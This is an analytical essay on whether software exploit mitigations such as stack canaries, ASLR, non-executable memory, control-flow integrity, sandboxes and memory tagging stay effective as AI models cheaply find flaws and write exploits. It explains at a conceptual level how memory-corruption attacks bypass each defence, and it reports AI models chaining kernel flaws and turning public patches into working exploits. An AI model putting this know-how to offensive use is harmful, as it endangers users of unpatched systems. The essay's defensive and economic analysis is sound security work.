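# Can exploit mitigations keep up with AI-driven exploit development?

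## How software exploits work and what mitigations do

An exploit mitigation leaves a software flaw in place but makes it harder or impossible to use in an attack. Operating systems, browsers and phones ship with several mitigations, mostly invisible to the user. They exist because nobody knows how to write large programs without flaws. Much of the world's basic software is written in C and C++, which make one dangerous kind of mistake easy. In a survey of the available defences, Szekeres, Payer and colleagues (2014) put the amount of such code already in use at billions of lines, too much to rewrite.

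A vulnerability is a flaw that could let someone break a system's security rules. NIST, the US standards agency, lists several definitions, and the broader ones include weak procedures and controls as well as bad code. An exploit is a working program or input that uses one or more vulnerabilities to break those rules, for example by reading a stranger's files or running the attacker's code on the victim's machine. Miller (2020), a security engineer at Microsoft, reported that most of the vulnerabilities the company patched between 2006 and 2019 were not known to have been exploited in real attacks.

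Turning a vulnerability into an exploit has been slow work for skilled people, and AI systems now do much of it. In April 2026, Carlini, Cheng and colleagues reported in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* that the AI company Anthropic's model had written exploits in hours that professional testers said would have taken them weeks. Defenders keep adding mitigations and moving code into memory-safe languages, whose rules prevent most of the mistakes that C and C++ allow. The question is whether these defenses make working exploits harder to write as fast as AI makes them easier. The answer may well differ from one protection to the next, since AI arguably does the most damage to protections that only make an attack tedious.

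### From a coding error to an attack

A running program keeps its data in memory, which behaves like a long row of numbered boxes. Suppose a program on a server sets aside 64 boxes, called a buffer, for a user's name, and the programmer forgets to check that the name fits before copying it in from the network. A 100-character name fills the 64 boxes and the next 36 as well. This is an out-of-bounds write. GCVE's *Out-of-bounds Write* entry, part of a public catalogue of software weaknesses, defines it as writing data "past the end, or before the beginning, of the intended buffer".

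The program carries on if those 36 boxes held nothing important, and probably crashes if they held something it needs. But some boxes hold addresses that determine which instruction the processor runs next. The best known is the return address. Whenever one part of a program calls another, the machine saves the address where it should resume afterwards. It keeps this address on the stack, a region of memory that also holds short-lived data such as the name. An attacker who chooses the surplus characters may be able to replace the return address and so control where the program resumes. Portland State University's *Memory Corruption and Exploit Mitigations*, a course page for beginners, traces the whole class of bug partly to an old decision to store instructions and data in the same memory, with no hardware tag to mark which is which.

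Szekeres and colleagues point out that the C and C++ standards leave the result of writing beyond an array undefined and make the programmer responsible for checking bounds. Their survey distinguishes spatial errors, like the overlong name, from temporal ones. In a temporal error, usually called use-after-free, a program keeps using memory after giving it up, when other data may occupy it. Either kind of error can lead to memory corruption, in which a program reads or writes memory it should not touch.

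Memory errors account for a large share of serious flaws, at least in software written in these languages. Chromium's *Memory safety* page, from the open-source project behind the Chrome browser, analyses 912 high-severity or critical bugs since 2015. Around 70% were memory errors, and half of those were use-after-free errors. Google (2024) estimated that memory errors make up 75% of the catalogued vulnerabilities that attackers exploited before the software's maker knew of them. Attackers also exploit other kinds of flaws. In MITRE's *2025 CWE Top 25 Most Dangerous Software Weaknesses* (2025), out-of-bounds writes rank fifth and account for 12 entries in a catalogue of vulnerabilities that attackers are known to have used. Operating-system command injection, in which a program passes an attacker's text to the system as a command, ranks ninth but accounts for 20 entries, and protections against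 memory corruption do not prevent it.

Finding a flaw is only the first step in building an exploit. Anthropic's model found a 16-year-old out-of-bounds write in FFmpeg, a library that many video services depend on, but Carlini and colleagues thought it would be challenging to turn into a working exploit because it lets an attacker write only a few bytes. To get further, an attacker has to gain control over memory. *ExploitGym* (Wang, Schiller and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark that tests AI agents on building exploits, describes a gradual progression from a small error, such as an overflow of a few bytes, to the ability to read or write memory at will, and then to a concrete result such as running unauthorised code. Exploit writers call each ability gained in this process a primitive.

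An attacker must also get past the system's protections. Each usually takes away one thing the attacker needs, and often the attacker can get it back only with another vulnerability. An exploit that needs several vulnerabilities in sequence is called an exploit chain. Carlini and colleagues note that a single vulnerability in an operating system's kernel, the core that controls everything else, frequently permits only one forbidden action, either reading memory or writing it, and that neither is much use alone when all the defences are on. In *Trends and Challenges in the Vulnerability Mitigation Landscape*, Miller (2019) described a two-decade shift from easily exploited stack overruns to complex and expensive exploit chains.

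The finished exploit also has to be reliable. Memory layouts differ between machines and between runs, and a protection that detects an attack typically stops the program, so a failed attempt can crash the target and alert its owner. An exploit that works one time in fifty may be enough for a researcher showing that an attack is possible, but a spy who gets only one try needs a much more reliable one.

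How much of this work the attacker must do depends on who already knows about the flaw. A zero-day is a vulnerability unknown to the software's maker; NIST's *zero day attack* entry also covers hardware and firmware. An n-day is a publicly known vulnerability that remains unpatched on some machines. The attacker doesn't have to search for an n-day, because the patch shows where the flaw was. Carlini and colleagues consider n-days more dangerous in some ways, because the only delay between disclosure and mass exploitation is the time it takes to turn a patch into a working exploit. A mitigation that lengthens this delay gives users more time to install the patch.

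### What each protection denies the attacker

Szekeres and colleagues divided memory-corruption attacks into six steps, from the first stray pointer (a pointer is a stored memory address) to running the attacker's code. The common protections interrupt the attack at different steps, and the example of the overlong name illustrates most of them.

Memory tagging acts earliest. The hardware gives each piece of memory a small label, gives the same label to the pointer the program should use to reach it, and compares the two on each access. If the boxes set aside for the name have a different label from their neighbours, an out-of-bounds write fails as soon as it crosses into the neighbouring piece. However, there are few labels, so two pieces of memory can share one by chance. Apple's Memory Integrity Enforcement, discussed later with the tests of fully protected systems, builds on this idea.

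A stack canary allows an overflow to happen and detects it afterwards. The kernel's version, described on Ubuntu's *Kernel protections* page, puts a small random value on the stack between a function's local variables and the return address, and checks it before the function returns. An overflow that writes through consecutive memory must overwrite the canary before it reaches the return address, so the attacker can no longer replace that address unnoticed. A canary does not protect against a write that lands directly on the return address. Its value also has to stay secret, as Cook (2017) stressed in an article on Linux kernel security. Szekeres and colleagues report that canaries typically slow programs by less than 1%, which largely explains why they are so widely used.

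A shadow stack protects the same address without relying on a secret. The machine keeps a second copy of every return address in memory that ordinary instructions cannot change, and compares the two copies when a function returns, so an attacker gains nothing by overwriting the ordinary copy. Intel has added shadow stacks to its processors as part of its Control-flow Enforcement Technology. According to PortSwigger's *Exploit mitigation can only go so far*, Ben Hawkes, who led Google's bug-hunting team Project Zero, expected in 2019 that the technology would help but might be many years from broad adoption.

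Non-executable memory stops attackers from running code they inject. Early exploits placed their own instructions in the overflowing data and then redirected the processor to them. The W^X ("write or execute") rule allows a page of memory to be writable or executable but never both, so the processor will not run anything that arrived as data. Microsoft calls the non-executable half of this rule Data Execution Prevention, or DEP. With hardware support, enforcing the rule adds almost no overhead. Attackers responded by reusing instructions already in the program, which W^X does not prevent. The rule is also difficult to apply in browsers, because they translate JavaScript into machine code as they run and so must write memory that they will then execute.

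An attacker has to know where existing code is in memory to reuse it. Address space layout randomisation (ASLR) hides those locations by loading the parts of a program at random positions, and KASLR does the same for the kernel. In 2014, Szekeres and colleagues rated ASLR the most comprehensive protection in wide use because it hampers nearly every attack that involves changing an address. However, a single information leak, a flaw that reveals a memory address, can undo the randomisation.

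Control-flow integrity (CFI) restricts where a program may jump. Before the program runs, an analysis lists the legitimate destinations for each indirect jump or call, meaning one whose target the program looks up as it runs. Checks at run time enforce the list, so an attacker who has replaced an address can use it only to reach a listed destination. A longer list gives the attacker more places to go. According to *Control-Flow Integrity* (2016), a comparison of such schemes, program analysis always allows more destinations than the program really uses, and the number allowed varies greatly between schemes. CFI also doesn't stop attacks that leave the program's jumps alone, such as one in which the surplus characters of the name overwrite the value that records whether the user is an administrator.

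A sandbox limits what a compromised program or component can reach after these mitigations have failed. Szekeres and colleagues describe it as confining the attacker without preventing the compromise. Browsers rely heavily on sandboxes, and Chromium's design has always assumed that memory bugs exist. Some sandboxes sit inside a single program, such as the one in V8, Chrome's JavaScript engine. Wang and colleagues explain that it replaces raw addresses with entries in a table of limited size, so a corrupted object does not directly give the attacker an arbitrary address. An attacker who wants to control the whole machine then needs another vulnerability in the sandbox itself, which is why browser exploits tend to chain vulnerabilities together.

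### Four ways to defend

Defenders have four strategies against memory corruption. They can find and patch individual flaws, prevent the whole class of flaw from arising, block exploitation of the flaws that remain, or contain the damage with a sandbox. Canaries, shadow stacks, W^X, randomisation and CFI are all meant to block exploitation. Memory tagging serves two of these strategies, since it blocks exploitation on a customer's phone and also helps developers find bugs during testing.

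Large vendors pursue several of these at once. PortSwigger's report on Miller's 2019 talk describes a Microsoft strategy of eliminating bugs, breaking exploitation techniques, containing damage and, if all else fails, limiting how long an exploit is useful. That last aim belongs with removal, because a patch doesn't remove a bug from a machine until somebody installs it.

In *Eliminating Memory Safety Vulnerabilities at the Source* (2024), Google's engineers argue for shifting effort towards prevention. They describe four generations of defence: patching, mitigation, automated bug-hunting, and languages and libraries that prevent programmers from writing the flaw. They object to mitigations largely because each one uses processing time, memory and battery life on every device for the life of the product, while attackers keep finding ways round it and better tools keep making exploits easier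 to write. They see this as an arms race in which defenders can make attackers use more resources only by using more of their own. Containment can also slow software considerably. Once Chromium had a QR-code generator written in the memory-safe language Rust, its developers could remove the sandbox around it, and it ran 20 times faster.

Preventing flaws is attractive because it leaves nothing to exploit. *Categorically Unsafe Software*, from the US cybersecurity agency CISA, urges manufacturers to eliminate entire classes of defect, including memory flaws. Google reports that memory flaws in Android have fallen steeply since the team began writing new code in safer languages. These languages do not rule out every memory flaw, however. Rust lets a programmer mark a passage as "unsafe" and handle raw memory addresses there, and software that deals directly with hardware cannot avoid doing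 so. Carlini and colleagues report that Anthropic's model found an out-of-bounds write in such a passage of a virtual machine monitor, the software that keeps cloud customers apart on a shared computer, but could not produce a working exploit.

Miller rated possible lasting solutions on four criteria: completeness (does it cover the whole class of flaw?), enforceability (can an organisation make its developers comply?), verifiability (can anyone check that they did?) and developer friction (how much does it hinder programmers?). A written rule such as "always check the length" would have guarded against the overlong name, but it is hard to enforce and verify. A compiler that rejects unchecked copies makes both much easier.

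### Friction and hard barriers

Some blocking measures work by friction. They make an attack slow or tedious, but a patient attacker can still succeed using only the vulnerability they already have. A hard barrier stops the attack unless the attacker finds another flaw or a gap in the barrier's coverage. Carlini and colleagues used these terms when they suggested that defenders may have to re-examine measures whose value comes mainly from friction. They gave W^X and KASLR as examples of hard barriers.

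KASLR seems out of place in that pair. The Linux kernel documentation's *Kernel Self-Protection* divides protections into deterministic ones, such as memory that nothing can write to, and statistical ones, which an attacker can overcome by gathering enough information about the running system. It classifies both KASLR and canaries as statistical. I don't think the two classifications conflict, because they measure different things.

 

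KASLR is a statistical mitigation because it relies on a secret number. But it is a hard barrier for an attacker who can write anywhere in kernel memory and read none of it. This attacker doesn't know what a write will hit, and repeated guessing doesn't help much because a wrong guess is likely to crash the machine. The attacker must first use a second vulnerability to reveal the memory layout, so the exploit has to chain the two.

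Kernel address space layout randomisation (KASLR) adds only one step to an attack on a system that already leaks its kernel addresses. Cook called it contentious in 2017 because local users had so many ways to expose the random offset. Randomisation also needs many possible positions, because it does little more than slow an attacker who can find the right one by repeated guessing. Szekeres and colleagues warned that older 32-bit systems had too few positions to withstand this.

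A protection's strength also depends on how much code it covers. Anthropic's model found a 17-year-old stack overflow in the FreeBSD operating system's file-sharing server, the type of flaw that canaries are designed to catch. Carlini and colleagues say that, from reading the source code, they might have assumed canaries made it unexploitable. But FreeBSD's developers had compiled the kernel with an option that adds canaries only to functions containing arrays of characters. The array in this function held integers, so the function had no canary. FreeBSD also didn't randomise the position of its kernel, and the model produced a working exploit. According to Cook, Linux had offered a compiler option with wider canary coverage since version 3.14 of its kernel.

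In *SoK*, a survey of how such defences fail, Jacobs, Ammar and Volckaert use "fragility" to mean a defence's tendency to fail when assumptions about its surroundings stop holding. They write that Nvidia's graphics processors lack basic memory protections that designers have taken for granted on ordinary processors for over two decades, so a defence that relies on those protections may not work there. They also cite work by Mergendahl and colleagues in which rewriting parts of a CFI-protected C or C++ program in Rust created an opening for control-flow hijacking, even though Rust and CFI each defend against it when used alone.

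## What economic reasoning predicts

Most mitigations make an attack more expensive, and few make it impossible. AI doesn't reduce all of the attacker's expenses equally, so a mitigation's value depends on which ones it raises.

### A simple cost model

The cost of an exploit has three parts:

*cost of an exploit = (flaws needed × cost of finding each) + labour of passing each defence + expected loss from exposure*

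A failed attempt carries an expected loss because the crash it causes may lead the defender to the flaw. Once the maker patches the flaw, the attacker can no longer use it or anything built on it. Security people call this burning an exploit, and vendors used to count on it. *The zero-days are numbered*, from Firefox's maker Mozilla, describes the old aim as making exploits so expensive that only attackers with practically unlimited budgets could afford them, and even those attackers would hesitate to use them casually for fear of burning them.

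Suppose an exploit takes eight weeks of an expert's time at $5,000 a week, for a labour cost of $40,000. A new mitigation adds four weeks of tedious work and raises the cost to $60,000. If AI then makes this labour 20 times cheaper, the exploit costs $2,000 without the mitigation and $3,000 with it. The mitigation still raises the cost by 50%, but this now amounts to $1,000 instead of $20,000. To bring the cost back to $60,000 through tedious work alone, defenders would need a mitigation that adds 232 weeks of expert time instead of four.

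Other protections mainly raise the attacker's expected loss. Suppose an attacker has to guess a label with 16 equally likely values, which is roughly the situation under memory tagging when the attacker can't read the labels. A guess succeeds one time in 16, so on average 15 failures come before the first success. If one failure in ten leads the defender to the flaw, the attacker loses an average of 1.5 flaws for each successful attack. At an invented price of $30,000 for a replacement flaw, the expected loss is $45,000. Cheaper labour does not reduce this loss unless it also makes flaws cheaper. If a replacement flaw cost $1,500, the expected loss would fall to $2,250, not far from the cost of the tedious mitigation.

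Defenders have some control over the one-in-ten figure, which matters as much as the one-in-sixteen. If the owner of a machine traces every crash to its cause, the attacker loses 15 flaws per success. If nobody reads the crash reports, the attacker loses almost nothing by guessing wrong.

One objection is that labour was never the main expense. *To Burn or Not to Burn* (Geer and Callas, 2017) quotes a study from the research organisation RAND, which found that most of the cost of a zero-day exploit comes from its value and short supply. This finding seems to be more about prices than production, since a seller charges whatever a scarce good will fetch. Cheap labour can still lower the price by increasing the supply. Payer, who co-wrote the 2014 survey of memory defences, predicts in *The AIpocalypse or how LLM-based exploitation is the new normal* (2026) that AI agents will destroy the market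 for exploits by making them a cheap commodity.

### What it means to offset AI

*The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025) lists several meanings of the balance between attack and defence, including the damage done, the difficulty of attacking and the stability of relations between states. It concludes that asking which side the balance favours is probably not very useful. Claims that mitigations "offset" AI are similarly ambiguous, because they can refer to the cost of an exploit, the number of attackers able to produce one, or the resulting harm.

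Cost can be measured as a ratio or as a dollar amount. The hypothetical mitigation makes an exploit 50% more expensive both before and after AI, so the ratio is unchanged. But an attack on the protected system now costs $3,000, less than a tenth of what an attack on the unprotected system cost before AI. A defender can use the ratio to judge whether the mitigation still works and the amount to judge whether anyone will bother to attack.

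The number of capable attackers used to depend on skill at least as much as money. Carlini and colleagues report that Anthropic engineers with no formal security training asked the company's model to find a way to run code on a remote machine, and had a complete working exploit the next morning. Anthropic had limited that model to selected partners, so access was still a constraint. Nobody can restrict an open-weight model this way, because anyone can download and run it. *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026) found that one such model, GLM 5.3, could use about $1,000 of computing to produce working Firefox exploits from published fixes that had not yet reached users.

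A mitigation that adds $1,000 to the cost of an exploit excludes hardly anyone, but one that the best downloadable model cannot bypass excludes everyone who lacks a better model or a human expert, however much they spend on computing. Protection therefore depends more on whether attackers can bypass the mitigation at all than on how much it adds to their costs, and it may fail suddenly when the next open model comes out.

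Harm also depends on how many people run the software, how soon they install the patch, and what the attacker can gain from them. An attacker can use one exploit on thousands of machines, so the cost per victim may be tiny with or without the mitigation. Cheaper exploits also lead to new victims. Chauvin argues in *Vulnerabilities and exploits* that many low- and medium-value targets have weak defences and have escaped mainly because attackers had better uses for their time. In the invented example, a $10,000 target becomes worth attacking when the cost of an exploit falls from $40,000 to $3,000. Harm could still fall as exploits get cheaper if automatic updates reach most users before attackers do.

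### Friction, barriers and the price of a second flaw

Carlini and colleagues expect protections that rely on friction to weaken, because language models run at large scale get through tedious steps quickly. They expect hard barriers to remain important. Payer goes further and thinks agents make tedious mitigations useless, since an agent can keep improving an exploit by itself until it has turned a crash into a full attack.

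The cost model agrees with both of them about the direction of the effect, though "useless" is a little strong. Friction also gives users time to patch n-days. But if AI reduces the time needed to develop an exploit by the same factor as the cost, the hypothetical mitigation's four extra weeks shrink to about a day and a half. That delay still helps some organisations, but few of them can patch everything in that time.

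The claim about hard barriers is harder to assess. A barrier such as KASLR makes the attacker find another flaw, so its strength depends on the cost of finding one, which AI is also lowering. Carlini and colleagues report that a thousand runs of their model over OpenBSD cost under $20,000 and produced several dozen findings, or a few hundred dollars apiece. Most findings will not be the flaw that a particular chain lacks, and they warn that nobody can tell beforehand which run will succeed. The model chained two, three and sometimes four flaws to take over Linux machines on which it already had an ordinary account, but it failed to exploit any of the kernel flaws that it could trigger remotely. Barriers therefore stopped some attacks, but not those for which suitable extra flaws were available.

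Barriers become much stronger if defenders also remove flaws. Suppose, again with invented figures, that an attacker has a 50% chance of holding a usable flaw in each component. An attack that needs one flaw is possible half the time, and one that needs flaws in three separate components is possible 12.5% of the time. If defenders then search the code and cut the chance per component to 10%, the one-flaw attack becomes five times less likely and the three-flaw attack 125 times less likely. Mozilla describes roughly this structure in Firefox, where attackers try to combine a bug in the code that displays pages with one in the sandbox.

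The calculation assumes that the components fail independently, but real ones may share code or authors. It also assumes that defenders search all of them for bugs. Still, it suggests that barriers and bug hunting make each other more valuable. Friction gains no such benefit because attackers don't need a second flaw to overcome it.

### What agents can search for

In January 2026, the security researcher Sean Heelan predicted in *On the Coming Industrialisation of Exploit Generation with LLMs* that "token throughput over time", not the number of hackers employed, will soon limit a state's or group's ability to develop exploits and break into networks. Tokens are the fragments of text that a language model reads and writes, and AI companies charge by the token, so the prediction is that money for computing will replace skilled staff. Heelan based it largely on experiments in which agents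 wrote more than 40 exploits for a small JavaScript interpreter.

He sets two conditions for a task to become industrial in this way. An agent must have the tools and judgement to search the possible solutions unaided and get further as it uses more tokens. It must also have a fast and accurate way to check a solution without asking a human. Exploit development meets both conditions unusually well. An attacker can install a copy of the target and experiment on it for as long as needed. Checking is easy because a working exploit does something the program should not allow, such as opening a network connection from an interpreter with no networking functions.

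Heelan adds that some searches can't be run on a copy. An intruder inside a company's network has to explore the real network, and one wrong step may alert the defenders and end the operation. He thinks his experiments provide less information about such tasks. He suggests watching for companies that fully automate the work of engineers who keep large online services running. This would be an indirect sign of progress, because an agent in that job can also make a mistake it can't undo, such as deleting the production database.

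The same distinction helps sort mitigations. If a protection behaves identically on every machine, an attacker can defeat it by working on a copy, where failed attempts use up only tokens. If it relies on a secret generated separately on each machine, the copy has a different secret, so the attacker must either find a flaw that reveals the real one or guess on the live target, where a failure may expose the exploit. This is why a protection that forces the 1-in-16 guess holds up better than one that only adds four weeks of tedious work.

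Heelan gives two caveats to his main claim. The interpreter is at least ten times less complex than those in Chrome and Firefox, and the agents used known gaps in the protections rather than breaking any of them in a new and general way. The second caveat is less reassuring than it sounds, because human exploit writers also use known gaps. Later results come from bigger targets, and no team of human experts works on their scale. EconoTimes' *GPT-6 Cyber Identified 81 Previously Unknown Firefox Vulnerabilities, OpenAI Says* (2026) reports that OpenAI's model reproduced 1,724 vulnerabilities in the Linux kernel and developed 948 working exploits that raise a user's privileges.

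But more tokens help an attacker only if there is a solution to find. Against a hard barrier, the attacker may have to use them to look for another flaw, and how much they help then depends on how many flaws are left.

### How the balance shifts as both sides spend more

Defenders can buy tokens too. Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), in *How does the offense-defense balance scale?*, asked what happens when attackers and defenders both increase their investment. In their model of the search for zero-days, a system contains *N* flaws. The attacker puts in effort *A* and the defender effort *D*, in units that yield one discovery each. A flaw is a zero-day for the attacker only if the defender has missed it, so the expected number of zero-days is

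*min(N, A) × (N − min(N, D)) / N*

The first factor is the number of flaws the attacker finds, and the rest is the share that the defender has not found.

Suppose a system has ten flaws, and an attacker and a defender put equal effort into finding them. If each finds one, the attacker has 0.9 zero-days on average, because the two have probably found different flaws. The average rises to 2.5 if each finds five, then falls to 1.6 at eight and zero at ten. More effort on both sides therefore helps the attacker until each is finding half of the flaws, and after that it helps the defender. Garfinkel and Dafoe call this offensive-then-defensive scaling. They treat better automated tools as an increase in both sides' effort, so in their model AI would first make security worse and then better.

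The model assumes that attackers and defenders find flaws independently, that nobody adds new flaws during the search, and that the number of flaws found rises in proportion to effort until none are left. Garfinkel and Dafoe tested changes to these assumptions and found that the basic pattern holds under reasonable ones. If both sides tend to find the same flaws, the defender does better. Defenders can win decisively in the long run only if they find a large majority of the flaws in their systems and do so faster than programmers introduce new ones.

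*Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025), a paper about organisations that lag behind in security, objects that the result matters only if companies invest in defence. The formula supports this. If there are ten flaws, and the attacker finds all of them while the defender finds one, the attacker has nine zero-days. A hospital that runs old software and has no security team may stay this exposed for as long as its supplier finds so few of the flaws.

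The model also assumes that a flaw is harmless once the defender finds it, but someone still has to write a patch, and users have to install it. Writing patches takes labour. Firefox's team now spends 27% of its engineering effort on fixing security flaws, up from about 10% a year earlier, according to a Taiwanese news report (何, 2026, *AI抓漏量暴增 Firefox團隊近三成精力疲於修補漏洞*). As of April 2026, maintainers had fully patched fewer than 1% of the potential vulnerabilities that Anthropic's AI model had found (Carlini et al., 2026).

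Unlike the model, Chauvin separates finding flaws from exploiting them. On his account, attackers and defenders used to examine only a small part of the world's code, so defenders seldom found the flaws attackers had found, and most of those flaws stayed usable. Fuzzing, which feeds a program huge numbers of random inputs and watches for crashes, did not change this much, because it takes labour to set up and leaves much important code untested. Because AI can examine nearly all code, Chauvin expects discovery to favour defenders in the long run, after a rough 2026 and 2027 in which patches spread slowly.

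Chauvin thinks exploitation mostly favours attackers. A working exploit helps defenders by proving that a bug report is serious and helping them decide what to fix first, but attackers gain more. As a rough measure of how much more, he compares the about 4,000 vulnerabilities rated critical in 2025 with the around 240 that CISA added that year to its catalogue of vulnerabilities attackers have used. He attributes most of this 17-fold gap to attackers' lack of time, which AI would remove.

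That explanation is probably incomplete. The catalogue contains only attacks that somebody noticed, and an attacker with one good way into a product has little need for a second. Some critical flaws may also have gone unused because mitigations made them hard to exploit. If so, mitigations account for part of the gap, and AI would close that part only by getting past them.

These forecasts differ mainly in their time frame. Payer writes that agents currently favour attackers, but hopes that code will improve as projects adopt them. Carlini and colleagues expect a turbulent transition, then a lasting advantage for defenders, as happened with fuzzers. Garfinkel and Dafoe's curve allows for both. Chauvin makes an exception for break-ins to live networks, where he thinks attackers could keep an advantage for a long time even if software flaws run out.

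### Are flaws sparse or dense?

All of this depends on how many flaws there are. *The Undiscovered* (Geer, 2015) takes up a question the security writer Bruce Schneier had asked a year earlier, whether vulnerabilities are sparse or dense. Fixing one vulnerability is a real improvement if a program has six, but has no measurable effect if it has six thousand. The answer also determines whether a hard barrier lasts, because if flaws are dense, an attacker can always find the additional one needed to get past it.

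Eric Rescorla had made the case for doubt in 2004. Rescorla, in *Is finding security holes a good idea?*, fitted standard reliability models to records of discovered vulnerabilities. If bug-hunting were using up the supply, the rate of discovery in a given release should decline over time. He could not rule out that it stayed constant. He also worked out when disclosing a flaw does more good than keeping quiet about it. Disclosure leads to attacks on people who haven't patched, at a cost *C_pub*. Silence costs nothing unless an attacker finds the flaw independently, with probability *p*, in which case there is a period of secret attacks, costing *C_priv*, followed by the same public wave. Disclosure therefore pays only if

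*p × (C_priv + C_pub) > C_pub*

*p* has to exceed 50% if the secret attacks would do as much damage as the public ones, and 80% if they would do a quarter as much. Rescorla thought rediscovery was unlikely, so he saw little benefit in the effort.

Andy Ozment disputed this. Ozment (2005) called the argument persuasive but examined its premise that two people seldom find the same flaw. In a dissertation on measuring software security, Ozment found a falling rate of discovery in OpenBSD and strong anecdotal evidence of independent rediscovery. A later attempt to measure rediscovery, announced in Schneier's *Measuring Vulnerability Rediscovery* (2017), did not settle the matter. The study's abstract suggested that rediscovery of flaws kept secret by the US government might account for up to a third of the zero-days detected in use each year. But Pindrop reported that a panel at the Black Hat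 security conference, which included one of the study's authors, reached no consensus, largely because the panellists disagreed about how dense vulnerabilities are.

Geer proposed estimating the number of flaws in software with a method biologists use to count frogs. They catch some frogs from a pond, mark and release them, then catch a second batch and count how many are marked. If *n₁* is the size of the first catch, *n₂* the size of the second and *m* the number of marked frogs in the second, the pond holds about *n₁ × n₂ / m* frogs. With catches of 41 and 62, six of them marked in the second, the estimate is about 424. For software, two independent teams would search the same program, and a large overlap between their findings would suggest that few flaws remain.

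Researchers using AI often find the same bugs. Willison (2026) quotes Willy Tarreau, a developer who sees reports to the Linux kernel's security list. He said reports rose from two or three a week about two years earlier to five to ten a day, and the list began to receive duplicates daily, which had never happened before. In May, GamingOnLinux's *Linux head says AI tools are great* (2026) quoted Linus Torvalds, who leads the kernel project, complaining of "enormous duplication". The Linux kernel documentation's *Security bugs* page now tells people to treat any bug they find with AI as public, because several researchers tend to find such bugs at once, often on the same day.

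This does not necessarily mean that the kernel is running out of flaws, because the frog formula assumes that every frog is equally easy to catch. People who use the same few models probably look in the same places, so their findings would overlap even in a very large pool, and the formula would underestimate its size. The duplicates are better evidence that people's findings are correlated, which by itself favours defenders in Garfinkel and Dafoe's model, provided that attackers use similar tools. Attackers may try to avoid doing so, and Chauvin notes that they already concentrate on code that they know nobody has fuzzed.

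Correlation also raises Rescorla's *p*, which strengthens the case for disclosure, although AI increases *C_pub* as well by speeding up attacks on people who haven't patched. Correlation also makes a secret flaw a poorer investment, because an attacker can't expect to keep it for years if many people can find it in the same week. Geer and Callas point out that exposing one actor's tool also ruins it for everyone else who holds it. Flaws then cost less to obtain but lose their value sooner, so attackers have less reason to use them sparingly.

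Firefox allows a rougher test. Mozilla fixed 271 vulnerabilities that Anthropic's model found in early 2026, and declared that "the defects are finite". OpenAI's model has since found another 81. Geer describes a second method for estimating a frog population, which assumes that each hunt removes the same fraction of the frogs remaining. If the two searches of Firefox fit that assumption, each found about 70% of the flaws present at the time, Firefox began with about 390, and around 35 are left. The 70% matches the low end of Chauvin's guess that Anthropic's model and earlier tools together found 70–80% of the severe flaws in the code the model reviewed.

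The agreement may be a coincidence. The two searches used different models, nobody has shown that they involved equal effort, and Firefox's programmers kept changing the code in between. If the second search took much less effort than the first, many more flaws could remain. Still, the second search used a stronger model and found fewer flaws, as one would expect if fewer remained.

Even if that is right for Firefox, it may not hold elsewhere. Errata Security's *Vulns are sparse, code is dense* (2016) proposed a third answer to Schneier's question: flaws are sparse within any one product that people study hard, but the world contains an enormous amount of quickly changing code. *An Analysis of How Many Undiscovered Vulnerabilities Remain in Information Systems* (2023) argues that any modern software in use always has more undiscovered vulnerabilities, and cites two security specialists who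 consider them dense in medical devices. Mozilla's optimism also depends on people being able to understand the code, and Mozilla warns that as AI writes more software, bugs could become more complex at least as fast as the tools for finding them improve.

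## What earlier mitigations did to attackers

Defenders have been adding mitigations for more than twenty years, and until recently every attacker wrote exploits by hand. Attackers found ways round each major protection, usually within a few years. Yet the number of Microsoft software flaws known to have been exploited soon after a patch fell by about 70% between 2010 and 2015. Mitigations may have made exploits permanently more expensive to develop. Or attackers may have moved to other flaws, other targets, or methods that need no exploit, in which case some of them could use cheap AI labour to return to the flaws they had abandoned.

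### From non-executable memory to sandboxes

Microsoft brought Data Execution Prevention (DEP) to ordinary Windows users in 2004, with the second service pack for Windows XP. A programmer known as Solar Designer had already published a way around this kind of defense in 1997, using an attack that reused a program's own code. Reusing code takes more skill than injecting it, but it doesn't require a second flaw if the attacker knows where the code is. On Windows XP, the system's libraries usually sat at the same addresses on every machine, so DEP on its own mostly made attacks harder without preventing them.

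Address randomisation came to Windows with Vista in early 2007. It made DEP much stronger by making memory addresses harder to predict. Attackers first used whatever was still at predictable addresses, then turned to flaws that reveal addresses. *Windows 10 Mitigation Improvements*, a 2016 Black Hat talk by Microsoft engineers, calls this the "info leak era". It contrasts a four-step exploit from 2003 with a later eight-step recipe that ends with escaping a sandbox.

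How long randomisation hindered attackers depended on the target. In browsers the benefit shrank fairly quickly, because the attacker's script runs in the same process as the flawed code, and a single powerful memory error can often both reveal the addresses and let the attacker take control. The benefit lasted longer elsewhere, and Microsoft was still removing predictable locations from Windows kernel memory in August 2016, nine years after Vista.

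Control-flow integrity held up for less time. Microsoft's version, Control Flow Guard, reached Windows 8.1 as an optional update in November 2014 and became the default three months later. It checked where a program jumped but not where a function returned, and it let some code run unchecked to avoid breaking older software. By the time of the 2016 talk, Microsoft had listed four general ways to bypass it and closed three, at least in its newest browser. The company was waiting for Intel's shadow stacks to deal with the fourth, overwriting return addresses. In June 2018, according to Microsoft's *Security Research & Defense* (2018), it removed Control Flow Guard from the programme that pays researchers for bypassing its mitigations, presumably because it no longer considered the mitigation strong.

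Sandboxes have lasted best. Chrome launched with one in 2008, and Windows 8 introduced its own in 2012. Google (2022) wrote that an attacker still usually needs a second flaw to get out of the confined process that displays a page. Attackers responded by looking for that flaw in the operating system or in the browser's main process, which has to be all-powerful because it coordinates everything else. In Google's sample of 100 recent serious bugs, more of the potentially exploitable ones were in the main process than in the confined process. Google thinks the main-process bugs are typically harder to use, because the attacker has less control over how memory is arranged there. Defenders can also strengthen the sandbox by blocking more operating-system functions, which gives attackers fewer places to look for a way out.

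By 2019, some specialists thought progress on mitigations had stalled. PortSwigger quotes Ben Hawkes of Project Zero as saying that this was true at least in browsers, and that exploit writers were ahead for the time being. Hawkes thought stronger sandboxes and better isolation between websites were the best investments against attacks that corrupt data without changing the program's control flow.

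### Microsoft's exploitation figures

The Black Hat talk covers flaws Microsoft patched from 2006 to 2015 that let attackers run code remotely or raise their privileges. For each year, it gives the number patched and the number exploited within 30 days of the patch. Attackers exploited 61 of 218 (28%) in 2010 and 18 of 414 (4%) in 2015. BornCity's *Microsoft analysis* (2019), a summary of slides by Matt Miller, puts the share at 2–3% in the years just before 2019. Microsoft credited its mitigations for the decline.

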